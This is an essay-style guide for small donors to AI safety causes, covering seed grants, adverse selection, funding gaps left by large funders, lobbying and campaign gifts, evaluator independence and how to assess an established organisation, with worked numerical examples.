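In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) advises donors not to wait until a project is about to collapse before funding it, even though waiting can raise the odds that their money is decisive. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has helped to choose grants for SFF three times, argues that if donors only pay for rescues, organisations gain by putting their best work in danger and lose out by protecting it. He would rather donors look for things that are not happening purely for lack of money, especially if nobody is asking for the money. Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, also calls waiting for a crisis generally uncooperative, and warns grantmakers not to give people a reason to hold back requests until they are urgent.

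### What a trial can teach

A trial can be worth paying for even if it produces nothing useful in itself. A foundation might, for example, be deciding whether to give a new group $1 million. There is a 20% chance that the group would use the money three times as well as the foundation's next-best grantee, and an 80% chance that it would use the money half as well. The expected value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, the same as the foundation can get elsewhere, so it has no reason to take the risk.

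A $50,000 trial that revealed whether the group was good or bad would change that. The foundation would give the $1 million only if the group was good, for an expected gain of 0.2 × $2 million = $400,000. Real trials are less reliable. If 70% of good groups and 30% of bad ones do well in the trial, the expected gain is $280,000 from the good groups minus $120,000 lost on the bad ones, or $160,000. That is about three times the cost of the trial.

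A trial is no help if bad groups do as well in it as good ones, and AI safety work can come close to this. Coefficient warns founders that non-profits have no rising revenue to show whether something is working, and that they may spend years trying to avert a catastrophe without being able to measure whether they helped. Trials are more useful for testing narrower things, such as whether a founder can hire people and finish what they start.

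A small donor also does not have the $1 million, so the trial they pay for produces the gain only if a large funder hears about the result and acts on it.

Uncertainty can also be a reason to keep the money for now. Stein-Perlman reports that almost all of their friends who know a lot about giving regret their earlier donations, because they have since found much better opportunities. Stein-Perlman thinks a poorly informed donor who expects to learn more generally does better to wait. This is a reason not to give before the AI companies' money arrives, though a weaker one for a donor who would not spend the extra year learning.

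### Starting a group that others will expand

The claim about later expansion depends heavily on the money expected from people at AI companies. New large donors will have few staff at first, so they will probably choose from organisations that already exist. People who pay for a group's first year in 2026 would then have some influence over where much larger sums go in 2028. EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff, who estimated how much new money is coming and argues that the next 12 to 18 months will disproportionately determine whether the field becomes large enough in time.

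To illustrate how much funding a new organisation could be worth, suppose a $100,000 grant has a 10% chance of creating a group that later absorbs $10 million and achieves 1.3 times as much with it as the next-best use of that money would. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that nobody else would have funded the group's launch.

**0.10 × 0.30 × $10 million × (1.3 − 1) = $90,000**

Only the 0.3 above the next-best use counts, because the $10 million would have done some good anyway. Measured against the good that the later funder's marginal dollar does, the donor could have done roughly $100,000 worth of good by making grants about as good as that funder's marginal ones. The seed grant is therefore slightly worse unless the project's early work is itself worth at least $10,000, a modest requirement for a $100,000 project. A donor who gave $5,000 of the $100,000 would account for about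 a twentieth of the total.

| Input | In the example | Changed to | Value of later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group grows | 10% | 3% | $27,000 |
| | | 20% | $180,000 |
| Chance that nobody else would have paid | 30% | 5% | $15,000 |
| | | 80% | $240,000 |
| Money the group later absorbs | $10m | $2m | $18,000 |
| | | $50m | $450,000 |
| Value of that money relative to its next-best use | 1.3 | 0.9 | −$30,000 |
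| | | 1.0 | $0 |
| | | 2.0 | $300,000 |

The result depends most on the last input. Halving any other input halves the seed grant's value, but lowering this one from 1.3 to 1.0 reduces the value to zero, however large the group becomes. Raising it to 1.6 doubles the value. Below 1.0, the grant does harm because it leads funders to move $10 million away from better work.

A group's later fundraising is therefore weak evidence that its first grant was a good one. Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, reports 30 launches and $500 million in follow-on funding, or about $17 million per launch, according to Manifund. If that money does 1.3 times as much good there as in its next-best use, the gain is equivalent to $150 million, but if it does only as much good, there is no gain. The fundraising total is the same in both cases.

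Stein-Perlman thinks most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding or creating projects far above the funding bar. Creating a $1 million opportunity that is ten times as good as the bar, and getting it funded, adds $9 million of value. Getting a $1 million grant funded at 1.5 times the bar adds $500,000. A multiplier of 10 instead of 1.3 would make the seed grant in the example worth $2.7 million. But a donor cannot know beforehand that a project is that good, and a donor who assumes a multiplier of 10 for every exciting proposal will conclude that all of them are worth funding.

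The donor, the founder and the later funder can all be right that the $9 million would not exist without them. Each can use that figure to decide what to do, but as Stein-Perlman notes, counterfactual claims like these do not add up to the total. Adding the three together to measure the field's success would count the same $9 million three times.

### Failure, staff and overheads

Most new projects fail or stay small. The example already includes this risk, since it assumes the group has only a 10% chance of growing. Such projects can be worth funding despite the failures if the successes are good enough, but frequent failure makes it hard for a donor to learn from experience. A donor who backs ten such projects has a 35% chance of seeing none of them grow, even if every estimate was correct.

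Drawing staff away from established teams is a more serious problem. If a researcher's work is worth $400,000 a year at an established team and would be worth $250,000 at a new group, a gift that lets the researcher move loses $150,000 of value a year, not counting the gift itself. The 1.3 in the example has to include this loss, which donors who look only at budgets will miss.

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) gave the standard reply that there was a lot of unused talent and existing organisations were not growing fast enough to absorb it. Hiring someone who would otherwise have no job in the field takes nobody away from other safety teams. Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, argued that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than founders, which drives would-be founders away and slows the field's growth. Both had founded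 organisations and acknowledged that this biased them.

The argument that new groups employ unused talent may be weaker now. Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a new group is more likely to take staff from somewhere that needed them. Coefficient is especially keen on founders who now work at leading AI companies. Their leaving may not take staff from other non-profits, although some of them may be doing useful safety work at those companies.

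Both views can be true if there are many capable beginners but few people who can lead a team. An experienced researcher who leaves a team to start a new group would then be a serious loss to that team, while the new group's junior hires would be much easier for other employers to replace. A donor can ask what the founder and the first few employees would do otherwise, and give most weight to the founder's alternative.

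Small groups also duplicate overheads. If ten four-person groups each spent $90,000 a year on accounting, legal advice, insurance and payroll, they would spend $900,000 in total. One organisation with all 40 people might spend $400,000, and the difference would pay for three researchers at $150,000 each. A *fiscal sponsor*, a registered charity that receives gifts for a project without charitable status and passes them on, can take over some of this work, usually for a fee. The extra spending gives the field ten teams that can each pursue their own approach without having to persuade the same director.

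Coefficient tells would-be founders that they are sometimes better off joining an existing organisation, which has expertise, a reputation and economies of scale. It suggests talking first to people already working on the problem, and it also accepts pitches for new teams inside existing organisations. Such a team can try a new idea without a new board and payroll, as long as the host gives it enough freedom.

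### Projects that do harm

Investors in start-ups can lose only what they put in, so one great success can make up for many failures. But a charitable grant can do harm far beyond the loss of the money. An aggressive campaigner can turn legislators against a whole cause, and a research group can publish something that helps to build more dangerous systems.

The value of careful screening depends on how bad the worst projects are compared with the best. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, five do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding all 100 produces 500 units of good. Screening may then do more harm than good, because it could reject the one great project, which may not look impressive at the start. If the five harmful projects each do 1,000 units of harm instead, funding all 100 produces a net 4,000 units of harm, so a donor who cannot screen should not fund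 any of them.

Founders of AI safety organisations may do great harm, and whether some already have depends on how one judges the AI companies. A commenter on Kidd's post suggested that the central examples of AI safety founders were the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, followed by those who started Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Many people in AI safety think such companies have sped up a dangerous race, while others think Anthropic in particular has made it safer. The commenter still wanted more people to found organisations, but thought the results of working in the field varied enormously and that nothing predicted them well.

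Professional grantmakers also disagree about whether some grants would do more harm than good. In 2026, SFF set up a panel of nine outside organisations to consider proposals over which there was such a dispute. It sent the panel 30 to 35 proposed grants, and the round ended with 115 recommended grants.

Having many independent donors makes harmful grants more likely, because a project needs only one of them to say yes. If each of ten donors has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. Having many donors also gives an excellent project that most people misjudge a better chance of being funded, so it is good for unusual ideas as long as the worst outcome is wasted money. Where a project could do real damage, a donor should give other people's doubts more weight than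 usual.

### Why nobody else has paid

A project may still be looking for money because other funders examined it and said no. Small donors face *adverse selection*, meaning that the projects available to them are not a fair sample of all projects, since other funders have already funded many of the best.

The effect can be large. If a careful fund reviews 100 projects, of which 30 are good, and backs 80% of the good ones and 10% of the weak ones, then 6 good projects and 63 weak ones remain unfunded. A donor who picks one of these at random has a 9% chance of finding a good one, down from 30% before the fund made its choices. If the fund had time to review only half of the projects, the chance would be 21%.

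Funders that reject a project often cannot warn other donors about it. A reference may have spoken in confidence, and publishing a list of rejections would put off future applicants and embarrass past ones. The reasons for a rejection can be impossible for an outsider to guess from a well-written proposal. An earlier grant to the same person may have produced nothing, a specialist may have found that an idea presented as new was routine in their field, or there may be evidence of faked data. Donors have sometimes funded projects to save time, feeling sure that the Long-Term Future Fund would back them, but in several cases the fund had already rejected them.

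But rejection is an unreliable sign that a project is not worth funding. Most rejected projects look too weak for their cost, and grantmakers misjudge some of them. Warning signs about an applicant can also turn out to mean nothing. A project may even have passed review and gone unfunded only because the money ran short, as happened to the 58 endorsed applicants that grantmaking.ai could not fund in the summer of 2026. In those cases, the reviewers' endorsement is a reason for other donors to give.

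Stein-Perlman's remedy is to ask grantmakers who may know something, although they may have to keep some of their reasoning secret. A donor with a large budget and friends in the field can do this more easily than one with $2,000 and no contacts there. The smaller donor can at least ask the applicant who else has seen the proposal and what those people said.

Mowshowitz instead suggests giving where one has local knowledge. He thinks the best opportunities that anyone could recognise are probably getting funded, so he is wary of those that are left. But a donor may know that a former colleague does excellent work and that no funder has heard of them. That donor knows why the project lacks money, and Mowshowitz calls funding it "a great trade". He is more enthusiastic when the case is harder for others to judge, provided the donor really can judge it, and adds that the gift may encourage other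 people to look at the project.

In the example with 100 projects, if a donor knows that no fund has seen the proposal, the chance that it is good goes back up from 9% to 30%. Knowing the founder's work firsthand could raise it much further. A donor who knows only that the founder is clever and likeable has learned less, particularly if the project is in a specialised field. Friends are also hard to turn down. Mowshowitz notes that Jaan Tallinn set up SFF largely so that others would make his grant decisions and he would not have to worry that everyone he talked to was trying to raise money.

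The objection therefore does not apply to donors with local knowledge. But many small donors lack it, and someone who finds a project through a website or social media post is in much the same position as the donor who picks at random.

### Institutions that now fund newcomers

Small donors once made a larger share of small and early grants, though never all of them. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a 2025 programme expected to spend about $40 million in five months, offered support ranging from credits for using AI models to seed money for new research organisations. Institutions have since moved much further into small and early grants.

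BlueDot Impact has grown fastest. At one early count, it had made 77 rapid grants worth just over $50,000 in total, mostly to people on its own courses. By late November 2026, the rapid grants programme had paid out $4.3 million across 1,359 grants, according to BlueDot's *Grants* page. The page also lists $5.3 million for career transitions, $1.5 million for 19 seed grants and $803,000 for 11 media grants. Applicants do not need to have taken a BlueDot course.

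| Programme | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days |
| BlueDot career transition grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 12 days |
| BlueDot seed grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 4 weeks |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Unpublished; €50m in total over three to seven years | First reply within 21 days (a target) |
| Halcyon Futures | Up to $500,000 for a career move, up to $3m for a new non-profit | Unpublished |
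| Coefficient's Project Tailwind | $200,000–$2m at the earliest stage, more later | "Rapid", with no figure |

Applying can take very little effort. BlueDot estimates that its rapid grant form takes about 15 minutes, and the GTR fund asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. BlueDot also runs a five-day incubator in San Francisco that offers up to $200,000 to people whose pitches it backs, and it introduces seed grantees to Coefficient and Longview.

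Coefficient Giving now actively looks for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, workshops, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. A founder whose idea is going well after three months can immediately apply for the next, larger stage. Coefficient can also move quickly when it is enthusiastic. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

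All this reduces the difference a small gift makes. If BlueDot would have approved the same $3,000 request, the donor has brought the project forward by about five days. For a $100,000 seed grant, the time gained would be about a month.

In the seeding example, the grant's expected value from later growth falls as the number of other possible funders rises. With one other funder, which has a 20% chance of saying yes, there is an 80% chance that nobody else would fund the organisation, and the value is $240,000. With five such funders deciding independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 33%, and the value is $98,000.

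The backers are not independent, however. BlueDot took over Coefficient's career transition programme in September 2026, supported by a Coefficient grant, and funders often consult the same people. If one rejects a project, the others are more likely to reject it too. This raises the chance that nobody else would pay above 33%, which by itself would make a small donor's gift more valuable, but five refusals are also evidence about the project and should lower the 10% chance that it grows. If that chance fell to 3%, the later growth would be worth $90,000 even if it were certain that nobody else would pay, which is less than with five independent backers. A donor who knows why the backers refused, and disagrees with their reason, is in a better position than one who knows only that they refused.

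The new programmes still leave gaps. Coefficient does not expect to answer every submission to Project Tailwind, and it automatically filters out those flagged as AI-written. Halcyon accepts applications only by email. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China. Some founders also get their first money through networks of individual donors. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot incubator in London in the winter of 2024–25 for eleven new organisations, several of which received initial funding from members of its Seed Funding Network.

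Adverse selection is a much weaker objection to funding a project like that of an applicant in India whom BlueDot cannot pay. No reviewer has rejected the project, and the donor can see that the obstacle is unrelated to its quality.

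## Work that large funders cannot or will not pay for

US law bars foundations from contributing to election campaigns, and a European think tank may not want to depend on American money. A rich donor may also not want to be involved in a particular line of work. A good group can be short of money for any of these reasons, and a small donor may then do more good by giving to it than by adding to Redwood's budget. These funding gaps close, sometimes within months, so a donor needs to check that one is still open.

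### Areas that Good Ventures left

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. The foundation had expanded so fast that its leaders could not give every cause enough time, and they wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in more. Many people attributed the decision to worries about public image. Moskovitz replied that he wanted "agency over our grants" and cared about where his own responsibility lay.

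The announcement did not name the areas, but Benjamin Todd, who had helped to choose grants for SFF, drew up a list in his January 2025 article *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. According to Todd, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks and outreach to high-school students. It had also dropped the "rationality community", a network around the forum LessWrong that includes MIRI, and work on questions that would remain even if AI systems did what people wanted, such as whether those systems can be sentient.

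Todd guessed that many groups in these areas, and in others that Open Philanthropy funded only partly, had access to about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He estimated that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round.

When the funding bar is higher, better projects go unfunded. Suppose the best unfunded group in a dropped area does twice as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grantee, so that *v* in the earlier formula is 2. If a gift to this group displaces another funder's money, that funder is probably SFF, whose next grant has to clear the same high bar, so *g* is also 2. Provided SFF spends the money in time, the gift is worth 2 whatever the chance of displacement, compared with 0.65 for the gift to an established group in the earlier example.

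In dollars, though, the gap was small. A tenth of the $168 million that Coefficient committed in 2024 is about $17 million. SFF was giving about twice that each year, so it could have covered the loss by dropping other grants. The bar for grants stayed high partly because SFF wanted to fund other things, and partly because Todd's categories were wider than the areas Good Ventures had left.

Much more money has become available to these groups since then. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing again to fund work on AI sentience, and to consider more right-of-centre policy groups case by case. Moskovitz's $29 million for SFF's 2026 main round is larger than the gap estimated above. In a summer 2026 bulletin, Manifund expected SFF to give $30 million that year, less than half of the figure it published in November. Oliver Habryka wrote in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that Moskovitz also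 planned to give Lightcone Commons $10 million over its first year if the first round went well.

Both processes rely on outside evaluators. In 2024 Moskovitz considered endowing an independent regrantor but dropped the idea because the public would still have held him responsible for its grants. Habryka, who also heads the organisation behind LessWrong, runs Lightcone Commons, and the platform's first evaluators include MIRI's co-founder and MIRI's president. Nobody on the platform can veto another funder's grant. But each funder decides whose advice to follow, so Moskovitz's participation does not guarantee that his money will reach the groups Good Ventures dropped.

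Some groups have found other backers for part of their work. According to a reply in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the research group Rethink Priorities lost money for work on insects, wild animals and, probably, digital sentience. The Navigation Fund had promised to sustain the insect work through 2026. Rethink had raised some replacement money for digital sentience, but nothing long-term.

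The simplest check is to ask a group which funders have supported it since October 2025 and whether Good Ventures would now consider it. Public records have become less useful. A commenter in *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* noted that Coefficient now shows only selected grants on its website, and recommended the independent EA Grants Database instead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond the $34.92 million that Tallinn was providing. Todd warned that a similar earlier list was not very reliable, because the evaluators had thought less about grants they could not make. The 2025 list also predates Moskovitz's gift.

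### Policy groups that need a particular kind of donor

In most charity work, it matters little who provides the money. Coefficient Giving argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that policy work is an exception, because legislators look at who funds a group. A conservative think tank benefits from visibly conservative donors, and a think tank that works on European law benefits from European donors.

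Todd thought that probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. He suggested that donors look in their own countries, and named the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain and CeSIA in France. Some Chinese projects can take money only from Chinese citizens.

More large funders now have the right nationality, among them Astralis, Macroscopic and the GTR fund. A British donor could ask a British group what share of its income comes from Britain and whether it has turned down foreign money. If it has not, the donor's nationality probably adds little. Even where nationality matters, a $1,000 gift will not change how a minister sees a think tank with a budget of $2 million. Several hundred such gifts might, since the group could then say that much of its money came from the public.

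### Lobbying

A US charity with 501(c)(3) status can offer its donors a tax deduction but can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations may pay for a 501(c)(4)'s non-partisan work, but they have to supervise how it spends the money, and most prefer to fund charities.

In 2026 some people in the field argued that individual donors should move their gifts from research to advocacy. They pointed out that the AI industry had spent more than $100 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which they took to be the largest 501(c)(4) for AI safety, had spent $310,000. Research groups were receiving grants of tens of millions of dollars. The advocates also argued that AI companies can ignore a new safety technique unless the law requires them to use it.

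Other donors agreed that advocacy was short of money but did not think tax status separated the groups large funders support from those they avoid. Palisade Research and PauseAI campaign as 501(c)(3) charities, and most large funders avoid them too. One critic noted that lobbying happens largely out of sight, which makes it hard to tell who is good at it. Another found that Coefficient had made more policy grants in 2025 than the advocates had counted, although these went to charities.

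The spending comparison is also weaker than it looks, because companies lobby about chips, data centres and many other things besides safety, and the size of their budgets does not show what another $5,000 would do on the other side. Research and advocacy also depend on each other. For example, a law that requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities is of little use until somebody has developed good tests. The argument for advocacy is strongest when a bill is close to a vote and a group has access to the legislators who will decide it.

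The lost tax deduction is a smaller obstacle for small donors than for rich ones. From 2026, US taxpayers who itemise can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income. The table compares two such donors, using federal tax only.

| | Income of $150,000, taxed at 24% | Income of $5m, deduction capped at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to a 501(c)(3) | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Part that earns no deduction | $750 | $25,000 |
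| Tax saved | $1,020 | $341,250 |
| Real cost to the donor | $3,980 | $658,750 |
| How much better a 501(c)(4) must be per dollar | 1.26 times | 1.52 times |

A donor who takes the standard deduction gives up even less, and often nothing.

Some advocacy groups are well funded or do not accept small gifts. SFF gave the Center for AI Safety Action Fund $1.6 million in the round Todd worked on, and Lightcone Commons accepts applications from 501(c)(4)s. In 2026 ControlAI, which briefs legislators about the risk of human extinction, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. Donors can look up a group's federal lobbying spending in its public filings. They should also ask the group who its biggest backers are, since AI companies now pay for some of this advocacy.

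### Election campaigns

Direct gifts to candidates are the one kind of funding where a small donor can give as much as a billionaire. In the 2026 elections for Congress, an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 each for the primary and the general election. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts, but they may not coordinate their advertising with the campaigns they support.

Many employees of AI companies gave the maximum. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analysed federal filings up to the end of March 2026 and found 302 gifts from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000. Donors gave over $12,500 on average, which implies that about 70 people gave. The median donor gave $6,500 and the most generous gave more than $146,000. OpenAI employees made 162 gifts worth over $300,000. The two candidates who received most from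 Anthropic's staff, Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, had both led efforts to pass state laws on AI safety.

AI-related super PACs had spent $25 million by then, about 28 times as much as Anthropic's employees had given. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that candidates prefer direct gifts because they control how the money is spent, whereas a careless outside group can embarrass them. A reader asked whether direct gifts had ever been effective enough per dollar to make up for a difference of this size. They don't have to be for a small donor, who cannot spend $25 million and has to judge whether $3,500 does more good in a campaign than in a research group.

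There is little public evidence on how much good political donations do. Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, has estimated that gifts to politicians and political committees do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, but much of the analysis behind such advice is private. The value of a gift to a candidate depends on how close the race is, how much the candidate would do about AI once elected, and what the donor thinks of the candidate's other positions.

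Campaign gifts have other drawbacks. Only US citizens and permanent residents may make them, and they are not deductible. The names of people who give more than $200 are public. AI money can also become an issue in the race. Opponents accused Bores of being beholden to billionaires after Public First, an advocacy group that Anthropic backs, supported him. With the midterms over, most donors have no congressional race to give to until the next cycle, though state and local elections continue.

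### Evaluators and AI companies' money

An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the company whose models it tests also funds it. Grants through a pooled fund make that financial tie less direct. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million, set up in 2023 to support safety research and independent evaluations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Tallinn and several foundations paid into it. No single company controls such a fund, but an evaluator that depended on it for its income would still rely partly on the companies it tests.

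METR, which measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Todd suggested METR to donors in early 2025 because its computing costs were rising fast and Open Philanthropy had not funded it recently.

This gap may grow as the others shrink. A strict evaluator might refuse the expected gifts from AI companies' shareholders as well as money from the companies themselves. It would then have to compete for staff with groups that accept such money. If it needed $5 million a year, a thousand donors giving $1,000 each would cover a fifth.

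A donor who cares whether a group takes company money should ask exactly what the group refuses. A ban on company grants may still allow gifts from employees, or free computing credits worth more than many grants. The donor should also ask whether refusing has cost the group any money, because a group with plenty of other income can afford the policy without small donors.

### Groups that depend on one funder

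Groups that are independent of AI companies often depend on Coefficient. Todd wrote that AI safety groups often got 80% of their funding from Good Ventures, and that donors who helped to diversify this funding could probably do somewhat more good per dollar than Good Ventures itself. The withdrawals of 2024 showed that a group can lose its main funder's support when the funder changes its mind. Dependence can also make a group less willing to criticise its funder, or lead outsiders to suspect that it is. When Transformer mentioned donations by Coefficient's staff in an article on campaign gifts, it had to disclose that Coefficient was the publication's main donor.

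One small gift barely reduces a group's reliance on a large funder. If a group has a budget of $2 million and gets $1.6 million of it from Coefficient, a $5,000 gift from another donor reduces Coefficient's share from 80% to 79.8%. Reducing that share to 50% without cutting Coefficient's grant would take another $1.2 million from other donors, or 240 such gifts.

The gifts can do more if the group limits how much of its money comes from any one funder. Coefficient says that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, so a dollar from someone else "unlocks" about a dollar from Good Ventures. This doesn't double the value of the gift, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else.

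A match from Good Ventures makes a gift more valuable only if money does more good at the group than at Good Ventures' marginal grantee. Suppose a $1,000 gift brings in a $1,000 match, and money does 1.5 times as much good at the group. The $2,000 then does as much good as $3,000 would at the marginal grantee. Subtracting the $1,000 of good that Good Ventures' money would have done elsewhere leaves $2,000, compared with $1,500 without the match. If money does the same good in both places, the match adds nothing. If it does 0.8 times as much at the group, the match reduces the value of the gift from $800 to $600.

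New donors also add little independence if they all follow Coefficient's lead. Someone who gives to a group because Coefficient backs it will probably stop when Coefficient does, so the group would lose both sources of funding at once. A donor who wants to make a group more independent should first ask what share of its budget comes from its largest funder, and check that the other funders' money does not come from the same fortune.

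### Do other donors' gifts go two to five times as far?

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2 October 2025), Coefficient gave one estimate for all these gaps together. It said that when outside funders asked for advice, it could usually recommend grants that it believed were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. The post gave four reasons but no calculation, so outsiders cannot redo the estimate for 2026.

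Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some areas is now a weaker reason for small donors to give, because Good Ventures has reopened several of those areas and Moskovitz is giving through other channels. Policy groups still need a variety of donors about as much as before, since more money from Coefficient does not add to that variety.

Coefficient also said that other funders could correct its blind spots. It admitted that it had been slow to increase its funding for technical research as AI models improved, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been doing so. Coefficient presumably has other blind spots now, but a donor would have to identify them.

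The last reason was that the whole field was underfunded. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate change in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as to AI safety in 2024. If the main AI safety funders give the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, and climate giving stays at its 2023 level, the ratio will fall to between five and eight. The two estimates may not count the same things, but the gap is clearly narrowing.

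Comparing opportunities with Good Ventures' marginal grant can also mislead. If tripling its budget has forced Good Ventures to accept grants half as good as before, the outside opportunities are now worth four to ten times its marginal grant, even though a dollar spent on them does as much good as it did in 2025. It isn't clear that this has happened, because Coefficient Giving says it is finding many grants it is excited about and still turning down good ones.

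Evidence from SFF suggests that good opportunities remain. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz reported that SFF's 2026 round had more money and much better things to fund than earlier rounds, and that he would have been glad for his choices to get vastly more than the round could give. So outside gifts can probably still beat Coefficient's marginal grant, but a typical small donor can't expect to do two to five times as well. Coefficient made the offer to people who give at least $250,000 a year, and its staff chose their grants. The money it directs for donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, so those donors may already have funded many of the best opportunities. Someone who picks a group from one of Todd's categories without help can expect only an average opportunity from those that remain.

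### Is the real shortage of grantmakers?

Some of Coefficient's own staff think AI safety lacks grantmakers more than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026 by a member of its AI team, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years but very few people can find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient hires one fewer person, the post argues, those millions usually "just sit in an account for another year".

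A commenter who had helped choose grants for SFF was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and the Tarbell Center. SFF recruits people for a month or two to find groups like these. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF may be doing harm.

The Coefficient grantmaker replied that the new staff would mostly plan strategy and start new organisations, which takes far longer than choosing among applications. The grantmaker also gave several reasons why a group that Coefficient likes may still lack money. A small gift is worth more in some of these cases than in others.

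| Why the group lacks money | What a small gift probably does | What to ask the group |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to rely less on Coefficient | Adds money that Coefficient cannot supply | Is there a limit on any one funder's share? |
| Coefficient thinks the extra work is useful but below its bar | Less good than Coefficient's marginal grant, unless Coefficient is wrong | What would the next $100,000 pay for? |
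| It has found new uses for money since its last grant | Starts the work some months sooner | When is the next renewal? |
| Its request is waiting for someone to read it | Keeps the work going until Coefficient decides | When did it apply? |
| Coefficient has just approved a large grant that few people know about | Very little | Has anyone promised money recently? |

More grantmakers would shorten the delays in the table. They would not raise the legal limit on campaign gifts, turn Coefficient's money into European funding, or make a group less dependent on Coefficient. Both sides are therefore partly right, and SFF's 2026 round was short of both money and time. Mowshowitz had more than 200 applications to consider in what was supposed to be 30 hours of work, or about nine minutes each.

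A grantmaker who gives out $30 million a year gives out about $15,000 per working hour. At that rate, a $5,000 request justifies 20 minutes of review. A small donor who has worked with the applicant can scrutinise the request far more closely.

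## How to assess an established organisation

Few small donors know anyone at METR or MIRI, but an established group has a public record, most of which can be read in an evening. The table lists the questions in the order worth asking them, because an early answer can make the rest unnecessary.

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| What is the group trying to change? | Its website and latest fundraising post |
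| What has it produced, and who has used it? | Its publications and annual report, then laws, company documents and other people's research |
| What does it cost? | Form 990, the US charity tax return, free on ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer; the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales |
| How much does it have in reserve? | The balance sheet in the same filings |
| What share comes from its largest funder? | Funders' grant pages, or the group itself |
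| How much more could it use? | Its fundraising post, checked by email |
| What would it do with the next $10,000? | An email to the group |

### From aims to the next $10,000

A donor should be able to state an organisation's aim in one sentence that names who would have to act differently. MIRI, for example, wants governments to agree to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Someone who thinks a halt is impossible or undesirable shouldn't give to MIRI, however well it is run. Mowshowitz has high confidence in MIRI but tells readers to support it only if its approach fits their view of the problem.

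Papers are the easiest results to find and to overrate, because published research doesn't necessarily reduce risk. Suppose a group publishes a way to detect deception in AI models. To make a difference, the method has to work, a company has to adopt it, and the company must not have been about to do something similar anyway. If the chances are 50%, 20% and 50%, one such paper in 20 makes a difference. Evidence that somebody used the work therefore matters more than a long publication list. For example, AI Standards Lab, which helps to write technical standards, has had some of its text officially adopted. Diplomacy is harder to judge. Mowshowitz had low confidence in the Simon Institute, which works largely around the United Nations, partly because useful diplomacy and mere talk can look the same for years.

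Cost figures are usually old. A US charity that follows the calendar year has until May to file its return for the previous year, or until November with an extension, so a donor looking in December 2026 will often find nothing newer than the 2024 figures. A project with a fiscal sponsor files no return of its own.

A charity's reserves can look larger than they are. US charities normally record an unconditional grant as income in the year the funder promises it, even if the money arrives over three years. A group can therefore appear to have two years of spare cash when it has already planned to spend that money. The balance sheet separates money with donor restrictions from money without them, and dividing the unrestricted part by monthly spending gives a rough estimate of how many months the group could operate without new funding. This estimate matters more than usual if the main funders'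 wealth rises and falls with AI shares, as Chen suspects.

The public version of Form 990 leaves out donors' names, so a donor has to look elsewhere for the largest funder's share, and press reports can mislead. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described Redwood Research as running on a $36 million grant. That same month, Coefficient Giving put its support for Redwood at more than $70 million over two years. The smaller figure may be an earlier grant or about one year of the larger one, so a donor who took it for the total would have missed about half the money.

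With these numbers, a donor can estimate the group's room for more funding.

**Room for more funding = planned spending + target reserve − current reserves − expected income**

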